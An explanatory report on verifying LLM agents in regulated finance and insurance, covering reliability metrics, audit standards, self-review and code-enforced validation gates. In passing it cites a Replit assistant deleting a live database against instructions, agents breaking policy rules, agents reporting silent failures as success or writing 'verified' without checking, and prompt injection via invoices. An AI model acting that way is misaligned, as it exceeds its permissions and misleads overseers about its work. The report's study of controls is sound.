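# Verification of LLM agents in regulated work: validation gates, audit records and when self-review counts as a control

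## Basic terms for agents, controls and audit evidence

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce new text in response to a request. An LLM agent is a system that uses such a model to work towards a goal over several steps, acting through software tools. It can look up an insurance policy, change a customer's record or order a payment. Regulated firms such as banks, insurers and drug makers have started to give agents some of their work. These firms answer to auditors and supervisors, who want to know how a firm would notice errors in that work. Verification means checking what an agent has done or is about to do, and keeping records that show the check took place.

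The easiest way to check an agent's work is to have the agent review it. Auditors, engineers and supervisors disagree about how much to rely on this self-review, and their disagreement is hard to follow without some auditing vocabulary and a little arithmetic.

Agents are already common in finance, though firms give them little freedom. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) reports a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates firms' conduct. In that survey, 80% of firms had deployed AI agents and only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays the Financial Times. About 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire, and they reported on themselves, so it is safer to read the 80% as "most". Outside suppliers provide 53% of the AI systems that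 firms consider most important, only 24% of firms claim a deep understanding of those systems, and 81% rely mainly on the supplier's own assurances. A firm in that position can't learn much by inspecting the model, so it has to check the output.

Insurers are further behind. *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026), from the EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA, covered 347 insurers in 25 countries. Nearly two-thirds used generative AI, most of them at the proof-of-concept stage. The law firm DLA Piper's account of EIOPA's results counts only 84 agentic uses among 957. These were mainly in early development, although some chatbots that give customers information on claims were already live. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026) reports that 52% of financial services firms worldwide are experimenting with agents.

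### How an agent differs from older software

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) describes an agent as a model that chooses actions, a set of tools, and a harness, which is the ordinary software that runs the agent. The harness sends the model the task and the history so far. The model replies with a message or a request to use a tool. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the history and calls the model again, until the task ends. For an insurance claim, the steps might be to read the claim form, fetch the policy, confirm that it was in force when the accident happened, look for earlier payments on the same accident, subtract the customer's share, and propose an amount.

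Regulated firms have used automated decisions for decades, but the older systems were easier to describe exactly. A scoring model, such as one that rates claims for fraud, takes a fixed set of inputs and returns a number, which a person or another program then acts on. Rule-based software may act without human involvement, for example by paying a small claim, but it only follows paths that a programmer wrote beforehand. In an agent, the model chooses each step based on the earlier ones instead of following a prewritten path. If it fetches the wrong policy early on, the payment will be wrong even if every later step is correct.

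The same claim can also produce different results on different days. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran every task five times. Where a model allowed it, they set its "temperature" to zero, which removes the deliberate randomness from its choice of words. Outcomes still varied because of rounding in the arithmetic and the way a busy server groups requests. A firm that buys its model from a supplier has little control over either.

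*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) compared 1,140 runs of six models on 19 tasks. Where an agent tended to use the same tools in the same order from run to run, it got 90.2% of results right, against 61.2% where the order was unstable. Differences in the details that the agent passed to the tools had no measurable relation to success. A shifting sequence of actions is therefore a warning sign, and it also makes auditing harder because there is no standard path to compare a given case against.

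### Step reliability and pass^k

Suppose an agent gets each step of a 20-step task right 99% of the time. If every step has to be right, the steps fail independently and nothing later repairs a mistake, the task succeeds with probability 0.99^20, or about 82%, so nearly one task in five fails. To bring failures down to about 2% of tasks, the agent has to get each step right 99.9% of the time.

Real agents can do better than this calculation predicts if they retry after seeing an error message, or worse if they carry a false belief from one step to the next. There is evidence that carrying false beliefs forward matters. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found that over 23,392 test episodes, reliability fell faster than in proportion to a task's complexity (a mixture of its length and subject area). The 82% is therefore a guide to how errors build up, but it doesn't forecast any particular agent's performance.

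An agent that succeeds at a task once may fail when it tries again. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k attempts. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass^k equals p^k. At 90% per attempt, the chance of eight successes in a row is 43%. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) cautions that attempts are often not independent, which is a reason to measure pass^k directly. To do so, a tester runs the task N times and calculates what share of all possible groups of k runs contain only successes. With 18 successes in 20 runs, pass^5 is 55%. Calculating 0.9^5 instead gives 59%, and Milletarì and Kundu show that this shortcut overestimates pass^k on average.

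An average success rate does not show whether an agent's failures are spread across all tasks or confined to a few types. Suppose two agents each handle ten types of claim and score 80% overall. The first succeeds 80% of the time on every type, while the second is always right on eight types and always wrong on two. Average pass^8, the chance that all eight attempts at a claim type succeed, is 17% for the first agent and 80% for the second. The insurer can find the two types the second agent gets wrong and send those claims to its staff. The first agent can fail on any type, and passing a single test of each type would not have revealed this.

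Measured agents fall between these extremes, and in different places. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, built 507 business tasks, including 100 in car insurance, and ran each model 20 times on each task. Ordinary code then inspected the records that the agent had left behind, so a confident closing message earned nothing. Claude Opus 5 had the best average, 66.5%, and its pass^20 was 47.5%. Kimi-K3 averaged 57.4%, only nine points lower, but its pass^20 was 17.6%. Had Claude Opus 5 had the same 66.5% chance on every task, its pass^20 would have been close to zero, so its failures must be concentrated in particular tasks, which is much the better way to fail. (Suppliers sometimes quote pass@k, the probability of *at least one* success in k attempts. On that measure, with 20 attempts, the small model Qwen3.8-27B scores 89%. Its pass^20 is 11%.)

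The evidence is mixed on whether better models are more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from early 2024 to mid-2026 and found large gains in accuracy but only small gains in reliability. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), which tested agents on tracing faults to their causes, found nearly the reverse. A stronger model solved few additional cases, but the share it solved on some passes and missed on others dropped from 32–36% to 7–8%. Consistency can evidently improve a lot from one model to the next, but a firm can't assume that it has improved on the firm's own tasks.

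### Controls, gates and self-review

A control is a defined step that prevents or detects a specified error and leaves evidence that it took place. "Have a look at the claim" is not a control because it names no error, so nobody could say whether it worked. An instruction to the agent is not a control either, because an agent can fail to follow it. Rabanser and colleagues recall that an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions that forbade this.

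The standard vocabulary comes from financial audit. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of US listed companies. *AS 2201*, its standard for auditing a company's controls over financial reporting, distinguishes preventive controls, which aim to stop errors from occurring, from detective controls, which aim to find errors that have already occurred. Guidance from the North Carolina Department of State Treasurer gives warehouse security devices as an example of a preventive control and a periodic stock count as an example of a detective one. The count doesn't stop theft, but it keeps the company from reporting stock it no longer has. Similarly, an insurer that reviews a sample of last month's payments can correct its accounts, but it has to ask customers to return any money paid in error.

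A validation gate is a point in a workflow that an action or release cannot pass until a stated check succeeds. In the claims case, the agent may propose a payment but has no access to the payment system, and separate software sends the money only after the check succeeds. A gate can also hold back a new version of the agent until it has passed its tests. The term does not specify who or what performs the check, which could be a few lines of code, a claims handler, a second model or the agent itself.

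In self-review, the model that produced an output also checks it, in the same session or a new one. A new session removes the earlier reasoning from the model's context but does not change its training.

Auditors assess both the design effectiveness and the operating effectiveness of a control. Design effectiveness is whether the control would catch the error it targets if performed as described. Operating effectiveness is whether it was performed as described throughout the period. Self-review can fail on either count. If the agent misread an exclusion in the policy when it calculated a payment, it may well misread it again when it checks the calculation, which is a flaw in the design. If the agent skips the check on a long, complicated claim and writes "amounts verified" anyway, the control did not operate. AS 2201 also counts it as a deficiency in operation when the person who performs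 a control lacks the authority or competence to do so effectively. The standard was written for people, and it isn't obvious what would establish the competence of a model whose answers vary.

The PCAOB accepts that a control can be effective despite some deviations. The vocabulary of controls also extends beyond work done by people. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* (2026) reports that COSO, the body behind a widely used framework for internal control, issued guidance in February 2026 on generative AI, including autonomous task execution.

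### The claims example

Suppose an insurer's agent proposes 10,000 claim payments a month, of which 2%, or 200, are wrong. These figures are invented, and the 2% error rate is optimistic. In the car-insurance tasks of Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 failed about a third of attempts, though many of those failures were incomplete tasks, which do not necessarily involve a wrong payment.

Now the insurer adds a check. Its miss rate is the share of the agent's actual errors that it fails to catch. If staff correct everything the check catches, then:

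remaining error = error rate × miss rate

A check with a 10% miss rate leaves 0.2% of payments wrong, or 20 a month, while one with a 60% miss rate leaves 1.2% wrong, or 120 a month.

A check's miss rate on planted errors can differ from its miss rate on actual errors. An insurer could plant typing mistakes in test claims and find that its check catches nearly all of them. The agent's own mistakes are more likely to be plausible amounts based on a misread clause, and the check could miss a far higher share of those.

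Checks also have a false-alarm rate, the share of correct outputs that they reject. The example has 9,800 correct payments, so a false-alarm rate of 5% holds up 490 of them. If the same check has a 10% miss rate, it also stops 180 wrong payments. Staff who review the 670 stopped payments will find nothing wrong with almost three in four, and may become less careful as a result.

The formula accounts for the number of payments but not their size. The 20 that go undetected could all be for cracked windscreens, or one could be a settlement for a life-changing injury.

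Even the check that misses 60% is worth running if it costs little, because it prevents 80 wrong payments a month. Relying on a check goes further than running it. A firm relies on a check when it leaves out another safeguard because of it, for instance by sending payments that a claims handler would otherwise have read. If the insurer believes its check misses 10% when it actually misses 60%, it sends out 100 more wrong payments a month than it thinks, and the check itself will not reveal them.

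### The question in dispute

There are four positions on when a firm may rely on an agent's check of its own work as a control. Advocates of independent review hold that a check counts only if the person or system performing it did not produce the work and is not subject to the same causes of error. Advocates of fixed-rule checks want ordinary code, which always gives the same result for the same input, to test each action before it takes effect. Others want approval from a qualified person who has the authority to refuse the action. The fourth position, to which supervisors' guidance often leans, is that controls should be in proportion to consequences, so self-review might be enough for a minor, reversible action but nowhere near enough for a large payment.

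## The case for independent review and what auditors accept as evidence

Advocates of independent review want the reviewer to be separate from the work and the check to leave evidence that an outsider can test. Companies already divide work so that no employee approves their own, and auditors already require more than a manager's word that a check took place. The advocates see no reason for a firm to drop either practice when it uses an LLM agent.

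### Why the reviewer should be separate

Segregation of duties means dividing a transaction among people so that nobody can complete it alone. At an insurer, one employee might assess a claim, another approve the payment and a third compare the payments with the bank statement. An employee who wants to steal then needs an accomplice, and an honest mistake reaches the customer only if a colleague misses it too.

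Fraud is still possible even though an agent has no use for the money. A claimant could hide an instruction to the agent in a repair invoice, an attack known as prompt injection. If the same agent rereads the invoice when it checks the payment, the hidden instruction could influence the check too.

Honest mistakes are the more common worry. The ethics code from the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants, IESBA (2025), defines a "self-review threat" as the risk that an accountant will not properly evaluate an earlier judgement, made by the accountant or a colleague, before relying on it in new work. This threat can arise without dishonesty, because an accountant who valued a building last year already has in mind the reasons the value seemed sensible. Under the code, the accountant has to remove the cause of the threat, reduce the threat to an acceptable level with safeguards,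 or turn down the work. The level must be acceptable to a reasonable and informed outsider, so the accountant's own confidence isn't enough.

The code binds people and applies to models only by analogy. The strength of the analogy depends on the kind of mistakes an agent makes. Take the insurer whose agent gets 200 payments a month wrong. Suppose half the errors are slips, such as two swapped digits, and half are misunderstandings, such as a wrong reading of an exclusion. Self-review might catch 80% of the slips but only 5% of the misunderstandings, because the agent reads the exclusion the same way again. It would stop 85 of the 200 wrong payments. A claims handler who catches 70% of each kind would stop 140, despite being worse than the agent at spotting slips.

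These figures are invented, and different ones could reverse the result. If 180 of the 200 errors were slips, self-review would catch slightly more, 145 against 140. The case for separation is therefore strongest where misunderstandings make up a large share of the errors.

The PCAOB's auditing standard AS 2201 requires the people who perform a control to have authority and competence, but it has no general rule that they must have had no part in the work they check. Small companies with too few accounting staff to segregate duties may use other controls if the auditor finds them effective. The standard also lists self-assessment programmes among the controls that monitor other controls. Advocates of independent review therefore have to argue that self-review is unlikely to pass the tests that apply to every control.

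### How auditors test a control

AS 2201 lists four kinds of test in order of how much evidence they ordinarily produce, from least to most: inquiry, observation, inspection of documents and reperformance. If the control is a claims handler's review of every payment above £1,000, an auditor could ask the handler about the review, watch it being done, inspect its records or repeat it.

- In an inquiry, the auditor asks the handler what she does.
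- In an observation, the auditor watches her review some claims. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the standard on audit evidence, notes two limits: the auditor learns only about the time spent watching, and people may work differently when someone watches them.
- In an inspection, the auditor reads the claim files, including her notes and the queries she sent back.
- In a reperformance, the auditor takes claims she has already reviewed, carries out the review independently and compares the results.

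Inquiry, or asking staff about a control, is never enough on its own to conclude that the control is effective. A claims handler who reviews every claim and one who skips half of them would probably give the same answer. Reperformance, in which the auditor repeats the review, is much better at distinguishing them because its result depends on the claim files rather than the handler's account. An agent's message that it has checked a payment is equivalent to an answer to inquiry, and is arguably weaker than a person's answer because a person may lose their job for lying to an auditor.

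PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) reminds auditors that they have to test a control directly and may not conclude that it works just because they found no misstatements. If an insurer knows of no wrong payments last quarter, its check may have caught them all, the agent may have made few errors, or nobody may have found the errors yet.

Under AS 2201, the amount of evidence an auditor needs depends on the risk, which is affected by how complex the control is, how much judgement it requires, and whether key people have changed. A supplier's update to the model behind an agent is much like a change of key people. Auditors generally expect an automated control to carry less risk than one that depends on an individual, though that expectation fits ordinary code better than a model whose answers vary. Auditors need less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than to conclude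 that it works.

According to AS 1105, evidence is generally more reliable if it comes from a knowledgeable source outside the company, if the auditor obtains it directly, or if it consists of original documents. More evidence of the same type can't make up for poor quality, so repeating a self-review doesn't make it reliable. If the agent misread the policy, asking it ten times whether the payment is right provides little more evidence than asking once.

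Amendments to AS 1105 on electronic information apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, as PCAOB (2025) confirms, so for many companies the 2026 accounts are the first they affect. They leave an auditor with two sets of duties:

- For information that the company produced, the auditor tests its accuracy and completeness, or the controls over them.
- For electronic information that the company received from outside, the auditor has to understand where it came from and what the company did with it. The auditor then tests whether the company modified it, or tests the controls over how the company received, kept and processed it.

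CalCPA, the professional society for accountants in California, points out that the amendments do not cover AI specifically, but they still affect agents. Suppose a garage emails an invoice, an agent copies the amount into the claim record, and the insurer gives the auditor that record as evidence of what the garage charged. If the agent changed a digit, that is a modification, and the agent's assurance that it copied the amount correctly is not a test. A company may not know that such copying takes place. The Center for Audit Quality (2026), a US body for the audit profession, warns that "invisible AI" inside ordinary business software influences how companies route and review work and changes what the evidence looks like.

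### What makes a review a control

Much of the checking a firm would ask an agent to do on its own work resembles what auditors call a management review control. Typically, a manager compares the month's actual expenses with the budget and investigates large differences. The PCAOB's 2013 alert states that a signature on such a review provides "little or no evidence by itself" that the review was effective. Auditors look instead for evidence of the steps the reviewer took to find and investigate differences, according to the Center for Audit Quality's (2019) summary of the alert.

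A review needs a stated criterion, meaning something to compare the work with and an error to look for. A review intended to detect errors is generally more precise than one that only identifies and explains differences.

Precision also depends on the level of detail and on how large a difference must be before anyone investigates it. Suppose the insurer pays 10,000 claims a month averaging £2,000, or £20 million in all, and a manager investigates if the total differs from the forecast by more than 2%, or £400,000. If the agent overpays 200 claims by £250 each, the total is off by £50,000 and the manager has no reason to investigate. A handler who compared each payment with its policy could find all 200 errors.

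The reviewer's inputs have to be reliable too. A manager who works from a system report that leaves out reopened claims will miss any errors in them, however careful the review. Finally, someone has to follow up the exceptions. A reviewer who writes "looks high" next to a strange payment and then approves it has detected an error but not prevented it.

### COSO's guidance on generative AI

An auditor has to judge a company's controls against the same framework that its management uses. For financial reporting, Deloitte says the most common choice is the 2013 framework from COSO, which is sponsored by five US associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) applies that framework to generative AI. In its announcement, COSO lists opaque reasoning and frequent configuration changes among the new risks. KPMG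 stresses in *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026) that the guidance is neither a new framework nor an update to the old one, and that it doesn't cover every risk or control. Firms may adapt the guidance, but many auditors will probably start from it.

COSO sorts uses of generative AI into eight capability types, according to what the system does:

1. extracting data from documents;
2. transforming and combining data;
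3. processing and reconciling transactions;
4. coordinating workflows and executing tasks autonomously;
5. producing forecasts and judgements;
6. monitoring activity for anomalies;
7. retrieving and summarising information;
8. working with people through a chat interface.

An agent can belong to several types. The claims agent extracts data from a form, chooses its own steps and processes payments (COSO gives insurance claims as an example of transaction processing), so its owner would have to combine the controls for at least three types. For all eight types, COSO wants firms to treat the system's output as an assertion that needs evidence, rather than as a fact.

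For autonomous task execution, COSO asks the firm to put a named person in charge of the process. Staff should simulate changes to how work is routed before they go live, and several people should approve them. Staff should also document the expected routing so that deviations stand out, and afterwards audit where the work went and how often people overrode the system. In COSO's example, a system sent an audit file to a junior employee because an entry about expertise was wrong. The person in charge then added a second check for high-risk files.

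These controls mostly govern who receives a piece of work, so they would do little to stop an agent that follows the right steps but pays the wrong amount. COSO's advice on transaction processing is more useful for that. COSO suggests posting transactions automatically only above a validated confidence threshold and sending exceptions to people. It also says that people who can change the system's settings should not review its output. Finally, it wants staff to redo some reconciliations by hand periodically, which amounts to reperformance by the firm itself.

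AI-powered monitoring is the capability closest to a model reviewer, because it looks for problems in a stream of activity. COSO asks the firm to decide what rates of missed problems and false alarms it can accept, and to test the system against past cases. Two people should control any change to the detection logic, and rules that suppress alerts should expire. In COSO's example, a system that looked for duplicate supplier records stopped finding matches when records for new suppliers used a local currency format. A firm that adds an AI check therefore has to budget for testing it.

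COSO asks for human corroboration in proportion to the risk, ranging from fully repeating the AI's work to checking a sample of exceptions. Where the impact is significant, it suggests keeping the AI's assistance separate from the authoritative decision.

Under COSO's definition, management relies on AI when the AI's output is part of the evidence that a control over financial reporting works. Suppose a system matches accounting entries to supporting documents, and a manager approves the entries after looking only at the system's output. COSO counts this as reliance even though a person gave the approval. It is not reliance if the manager redoes the matching for at least a sample and documents the result. By the same reasoning, a claims handler who approves a payment because the agent wrote "verified" is relying on the agent. The firm then needs records of the instructions, settings and model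 version, a rationale for its sampling, and evidence of how it resolved exceptions.

COSO lists five ways to validate AI output: human review, performance testing on prepared cases, comparison with independent models or fixed calculations, monitoring of outputs for anomalies, and validation by a third party. The list does not include review by the model that produced the output. Confidence scores are close to self-review, however, because they are often the system's own estimate of whether it is right. COSO accepts them for deciding which items a person sees, provided that the firm has validated the threshold and keeps sampling the results. KPMG also warns that confidence scores and logs need to be validated themselves. Self-review therefore has a modest role in sorting the work, once someone else has measured how often it is wrong.

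### Putting "verified" to the test

Suppose a customer claims £2,400 for a car repair. When the policy renewed in March, the customer's share of any repair rose from £250 to £500. The agent opens last year's policy by mistake and proposes to pay £2,150, when the right amount is £1,900. Its instructions end with "check your work", so it repeats the subtraction, gets £2,150 again and writes "verified".

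The subtraction was correct, but checking it, which AS 1105 calls recalculation, establishes only that the arithmetic is right. The table compares the step with what an auditor would look for.

| What the auditor looks for | "Check your work", "verified" | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| A stated criterion | The instruction names no error | List the points to check: policy dates, customer's share, exclusions, earlier payments |
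| Precision | Nobody has set a difference that matters | Hold any payment more than £1 away from the recalculated amount |
| Reliable inputs | The agent reuses figures it already has | Fetch the current policy and the original invoice again |
| Follow-up of exceptions | An exception has nowhere to go | Open a case for staff and record how they resolve it |
| Authority | The payment goes out whatever the agent writes | Put a validation gate in front of the payment system |
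| Competence | Nobody knows what the check misses | Measure its miss rate on errors that the agent actually makes |
| Evidence of operation | There is one word, written by the agent | Have the harness record which documents the agent opened and which values it compared |
| Separation from the work | The same model does both | None while the same model does both |

The step fails the test in every row, but most failures are easy to fix. The fixed check would catch the error in this claim, because the current policy gives the customer's share as £500. It would also give an auditor a record to inspect, although how far anyone can trust such records is a separate problem.

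The repairs also move much of the work to ordinary code, which can compare two amounts, look up a date and hold a payment, leaving the agent with reading and judgement. Suppose the policy excludes accidents that happen while the car is in use "for hire or reward", and the customer was delivering takeaway meals. If the agent first decided that the exclusion covers only taxis, it will read the same words when it fetches the policy again, and quite possibly reach the same conclusion. Better instructions could correct this misreading once somebody had noticed it, but they can't cover misreadings that nobody has thought of.

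An auditor could find the misreading by reperforming the check on a sample of claims, as long as the auditor reads the policies or uses a tool with different weaknesses. AS 1105 defines reperformance as *independent* execution of the procedure. Running the same model again would technically repeat the check, but it would mostly produce more evidence of the same doubtful kind.

### Separate but careless reviewers

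One objection is that separation guarantees very little. A claims handler with 300 payments to approve in a day may approve most of them without opening the file. If she opens one file in five and catches 70% of the errors in those she opens, she stops 28 of the 200 wrong payments in the earlier example, compared with the 85 that self-review stopped.

The objection is correct but limited, and the audit standards support it. Under AS 2201, auditors who consider using other people's testing to reduce their own should not use the work of anyone with low objectivity, however competent, or anyone with low competence, however objective. The rule doesn't directly govern who may review claims, but the same reasoning applies because neither quality makes up for a lack of the other.

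Auditors have years of training, and professional rules require them to be independent of the companies they audit, but they still sometimes issue opinions on internal control without sufficient evidence. According to the PCAOB's 2013 alert, audit firms did so in 46 of 309 audits (15%) covered by its 2010 inspections. Inspectors frequently cited inadequate testing of management reviews as one of the failings.

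Advocates of independent review can reply that a careless human reviewer is easier to find and correct than an agent that repeats its own mistake. Anyone who inspects the records would notice three hundred approvals at ten-second intervals without a single query, and the insurer can give that reviewer fewer files. An untrained reviewer may leave tidier records, but reperformance would reveal what she misses, and training might help. When an agent misreads an exclusion twice, the record may look exemplary because the agent opened the right documents, completed every step and reached the same answer both times. Reperformance would expose this error too, but giving the agent more time is unlikely to fix it. The insurer would have to change the instructions or the model, or bring in a different reviewer.

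This reply rebuts the claim that separation makes no difference, but it doesn't show that only a separate check can count. An insurer that has tested its agent's self-review on actual errors and found that it misses 20% knows more than one that sends every payment to a handler whose miss rate nobody has measured. Auditors would still want to know what kinds of errors the self-review misses, because a misreading that the agent repeats on every similar claim can add up to a large sum.

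The separate reviewer can be a person or software. For changes to AI systems, COSO accepts independent validation that is either human or automated. Ordinary software applies the same checks to the three-hundredth file as to the first, and it doesn't rely on the model's interpretation of the policy, but it can only check what someone has been able to write as a rule.

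## The case for fixed-rule checks before an agent acts

Advocates of fixed-rule checks would put a validation gate written in ordinary code in front of every action that matters. The agent can read documents, reason and propose any action, but the code looks up the relevant records and carries out the action only if it passes the firm's rules.

A fixed-rule check can rule out an outcome, whereas a reviewer only makes it less likely. If the code refuses any automatic payment above £5,000, the agent can't send £50,000, even if it misreads a decimal point, follows a hidden instruction in an invoice or behaves differently after a supplier's update. The check is also easier to audit, because an auditor can read the rule and repeat the check exactly.

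### Rules in the instructions and rules in code

An agent can break rules written into its instructions, although writing them there is easier than enforcing them in code. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. One test used the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, in which an agent changes and cancels simulated bookings under a written policy. In 52% of tasks, GPT-4o broke a rule that code could have enforced, despite having the whole policy in its instructions. GPT-5 did so in 20%. In a simulated medical-records system, GPT-5 broke such rules in 23% of ordinary tasks and in 62% of tasks where the user tried to manipulate it.

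Newer models probably do better, given the drop from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Firmer instructions also help, but they can reduce task completion. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested an instruction for agents to stop and ask before making an external change or altering something the user had not named. With this instruction, GPT-5.4's violations fell from 18.3% to 5.2% of 115 tasks, but its task completion rate fell from 95.7% to 79.1%.

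Part of the problem is that some tools carry out any well-formed request, even one that the firm's policy forbids (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026, *Reason Less, Verify More*). An airline's cancellation tool might check that a booking exists and then cancel it, although the ticket doesn't qualify for cancellation. No error message appears, and the agent reports success. When GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model, attempted the paper's airline tasks, 78% of its failures were silent in this way. An agent that reviews its own work after such a failure finds a record of steps that all appear to have succeeded.

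### One payment, step by step

In the previous section's £2,400 repair claim, the agent proposed to pay £2,150 instead of £1,900 because it had opened last year's policy. Here is a possible gate for this agent, with an invented limit of £5,000.

```
gate(caller, p):                  # p is the agent's proposed payment
    if p lacks a valid claim number, payee or amount:
        return SEND BACK, "incomplete proposal"
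    if caller may not pay this type of claim:
        return ESCALATE, "no permission"

    claim   = claims database [p.claim]
    policy  = policy in force on claim.accident_date
    invoice = invoice as the garage filed it

    if no policy, or claim is closed, or invoice already paid:
        return ESCALATE, "precondition failed"
    if p.payee is not the account on file for the garage:
        return ESCALATE, "unexpected payee"

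    due = invoice.total - policy.customer_share
    if p.amount differs from due by more than £1:
        return SEND BACK, "customer's share is " + policy.customer_share
    if p.amount > £5,000, or claim involves injury, or p asks for staff:
        return ESCALATE, "needs approval"

    return PAY, "all checks passed"

An error anywhere in the gate counts as ESCALATE.
For every proposal, log p, decision, reason, rule version, values read, time.
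```

The agent has to propose a structured action, with a claim number, a payee and an amount, because code can't reliably interpret "pay the garage what we owe". The gate checks the format, then the agent's permissions, which it reads from the login rather than the message. Next it fetches the policy that was in force on the day of the accident. That policy sets the customer's share at £500, so the gate calculates £1,900, finds the proposal £250 too high and sends it back with the reason. This gives the agent a signal from outside its own reasoning, which its "check your work" step lacked. The agent can now open the right policy and propose £1,900, which is below the approval limit, so the payment goes out. The gate checks that limit last so that staff only see large payments whose figures already match the records.

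These checks depend on where the gate gets its facts. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, built a gate that accepts facts only from the tools' results and the user's own messages, never from the agent's statements. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, goes further and allows a check to read only fields that the agent cannot write. Otherwise, he writes, the check "establishes only that the agent agreed with itself". The weak point in the claims gate is the invoice total. The comparison is sound if the garage submits the total electronically, but if the agent read £2,400 off a scanned page and typed it into the record, the gate is comparing two of the agent's own figures.

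In the gate that Yu and colleagues built, a customer's approval covers one attempt at one change, and the agent has to ask again if the attempt fails. Without that rule, an agent could get approval for one payment and use it to make a different one.

A designer also has to decide what happens if the gate crashes. Reddy and colleagues let the action through, which kept bugs in the gates from adding false blocks to their experiment. An insurer would want the action blocked, as in the pseudocode, and would have to accept that a fault in the gate holds up payments until someone fixes it.

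The log should record what the agent proposed as well as what the firm did. *Governed Agentic Process Automation* (Pacella, Papadia and Giliberti, 2026) describes a system that stores the model's proposal, any correction by the code and the final decision. An insurer can use such a log to count how often the agent would have broken each rule, which it can't learn from a list of correct payments.

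These checks don't work if the agent can make payments without going through the gate, so only the gate should have the password for the payment system.

### Gates on releasing a new version

The gate above checks a single payment against current records. An insurer also needs a release gate, which tests a new version of the agent or the rules on a set of cases before it handles real claims. An agent that passes its release tests may still get an unusual claim wrong, and checking single payments won't reveal in advance that a new model sends three times as many claims to staff. The number of test cases a release gate needs is a statistical question, because an agent's answers vary from run to run.

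Rules need testing before release as much as agents do. Yu and colleagues had an LLM turn the written policies of the τ²-bench airline and retailer into rules, then checked the rules with ordinary code. They found structural defects in 37% of the proposed airline rules and 13% of the retail ones. The retail policy requires the agent to identify the customer at the start of a conversation. The LLM turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was identified, including the tools that identify customers, so the agent could never have used any tool. Code can find this kind of mistake by comparing the rule with the list of tools.

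Other mistakes appear only in use. A telecoms policy told the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request, but the LLM turned this into a rule that banned payment requests *while* a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues caught the mistake by replaying the rule over recorded conversations from an agent without a gate. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful conversations. An insurer could likewise replay new rules over last quarter's claims and closely examine any that would have stopped most of the correct payments. Replay can't show what the agent would have done after a refusal, so it is more useful for finding bad rules than for predicting results.

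A rule can also pass a replay because no recorded case tests it. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes another system of coded rules for agents, treats such rules as an executable version of the policy, not as proof that the policy is complete. It recommends measuring which rules the test cases exercise, having people who did not write the rules invent scenarios, and running mutation tests. In a mutation test, someone deliberately breaks a rule, for instance by changing a £5,000 limit to £50,000. If no test then fails, the tests weren't checking that limit.

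### What gates achieved in tests

Reddy and colleagues ran the most informative experiment on gates for single actions. They gave an agent the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench, five times each, with and without four short gates. The gates blocked cancellations forbidden by policy, wrong baggage charges, changes to the number of passengers, and changes to any record the agent had not yet read. A task counted as a success only if the bookings ended in the right state, so any forbidden cancellation counted as a failure.

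With GPT-4o mini, the share of successful attempts rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with 15 new attempts per task gave nearly the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. Consistency improved more, with the share of tasks that succeeded in all five attempts (pass^5) rising from 8.0% to 26.0%.

GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, improved from 61.2% to 71.6%. On the 18 tasks where a gate fired at least once, successes doubled from 30 of 90 attempts to 60 of 90. On the 32 tasks where none fired, successes fell from 123 of 160 to 119 of 160, which is probably noise. If the gates caused the improvement, we would expect this pattern, since a gate that never fires can't help. But Reddy and colleagues ran the GPT-5.2 comparison only once, and the lower end of their confidence interval for the overall gain is close to zero. The evidence for the small model is stronger.

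In one task, a customer gives the agent a false time to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. The gate catches this by looking up the booking instead of relying on the customer's claim, as the model did. With the gates, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 handled the task correctly in all 16 runs, and no version without them did so in more than one of 16.

The gates varied widely in quality. Reddy and colleagues compared each blocked change with the benchmark's own solution to the task and counted the block as wrong if the solution included that change. They pooled several runs and added a fifth gate they had tried but left out of the main experiment.

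| Gate | Blocks | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation rules | 161 | 161 | 0 |
| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| Baggage charges | 42 | 2 | 40 |
| Basic-economy tickets | 18 | 15 | 3 |
| Number of passengers | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The cancellation gate accounts for nearly all of the benefit. The baggage gate was just as deterministic as the others, but it was wrong 40 times out of 42. Deterministic code repeats its errors for every customer in the same position, so an insurer has to measure each rule's false-alarm rate separately. Reddy and colleagues also wrote and tested their gates on the same 50 tasks, which probably inflates the results somewhat.

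Fixed-rule checks showed no benefit on eight tasks from the τ²-bench retailer, whose tools already refuse many forbidden requests. Successes fell from 40 of 64 to 37 of 64 with the checks, largely because of a bug in a gate. A firm that can build a rule into its payment system should do so, and then it doesn't need a separate check for the same rule before the agent acts.

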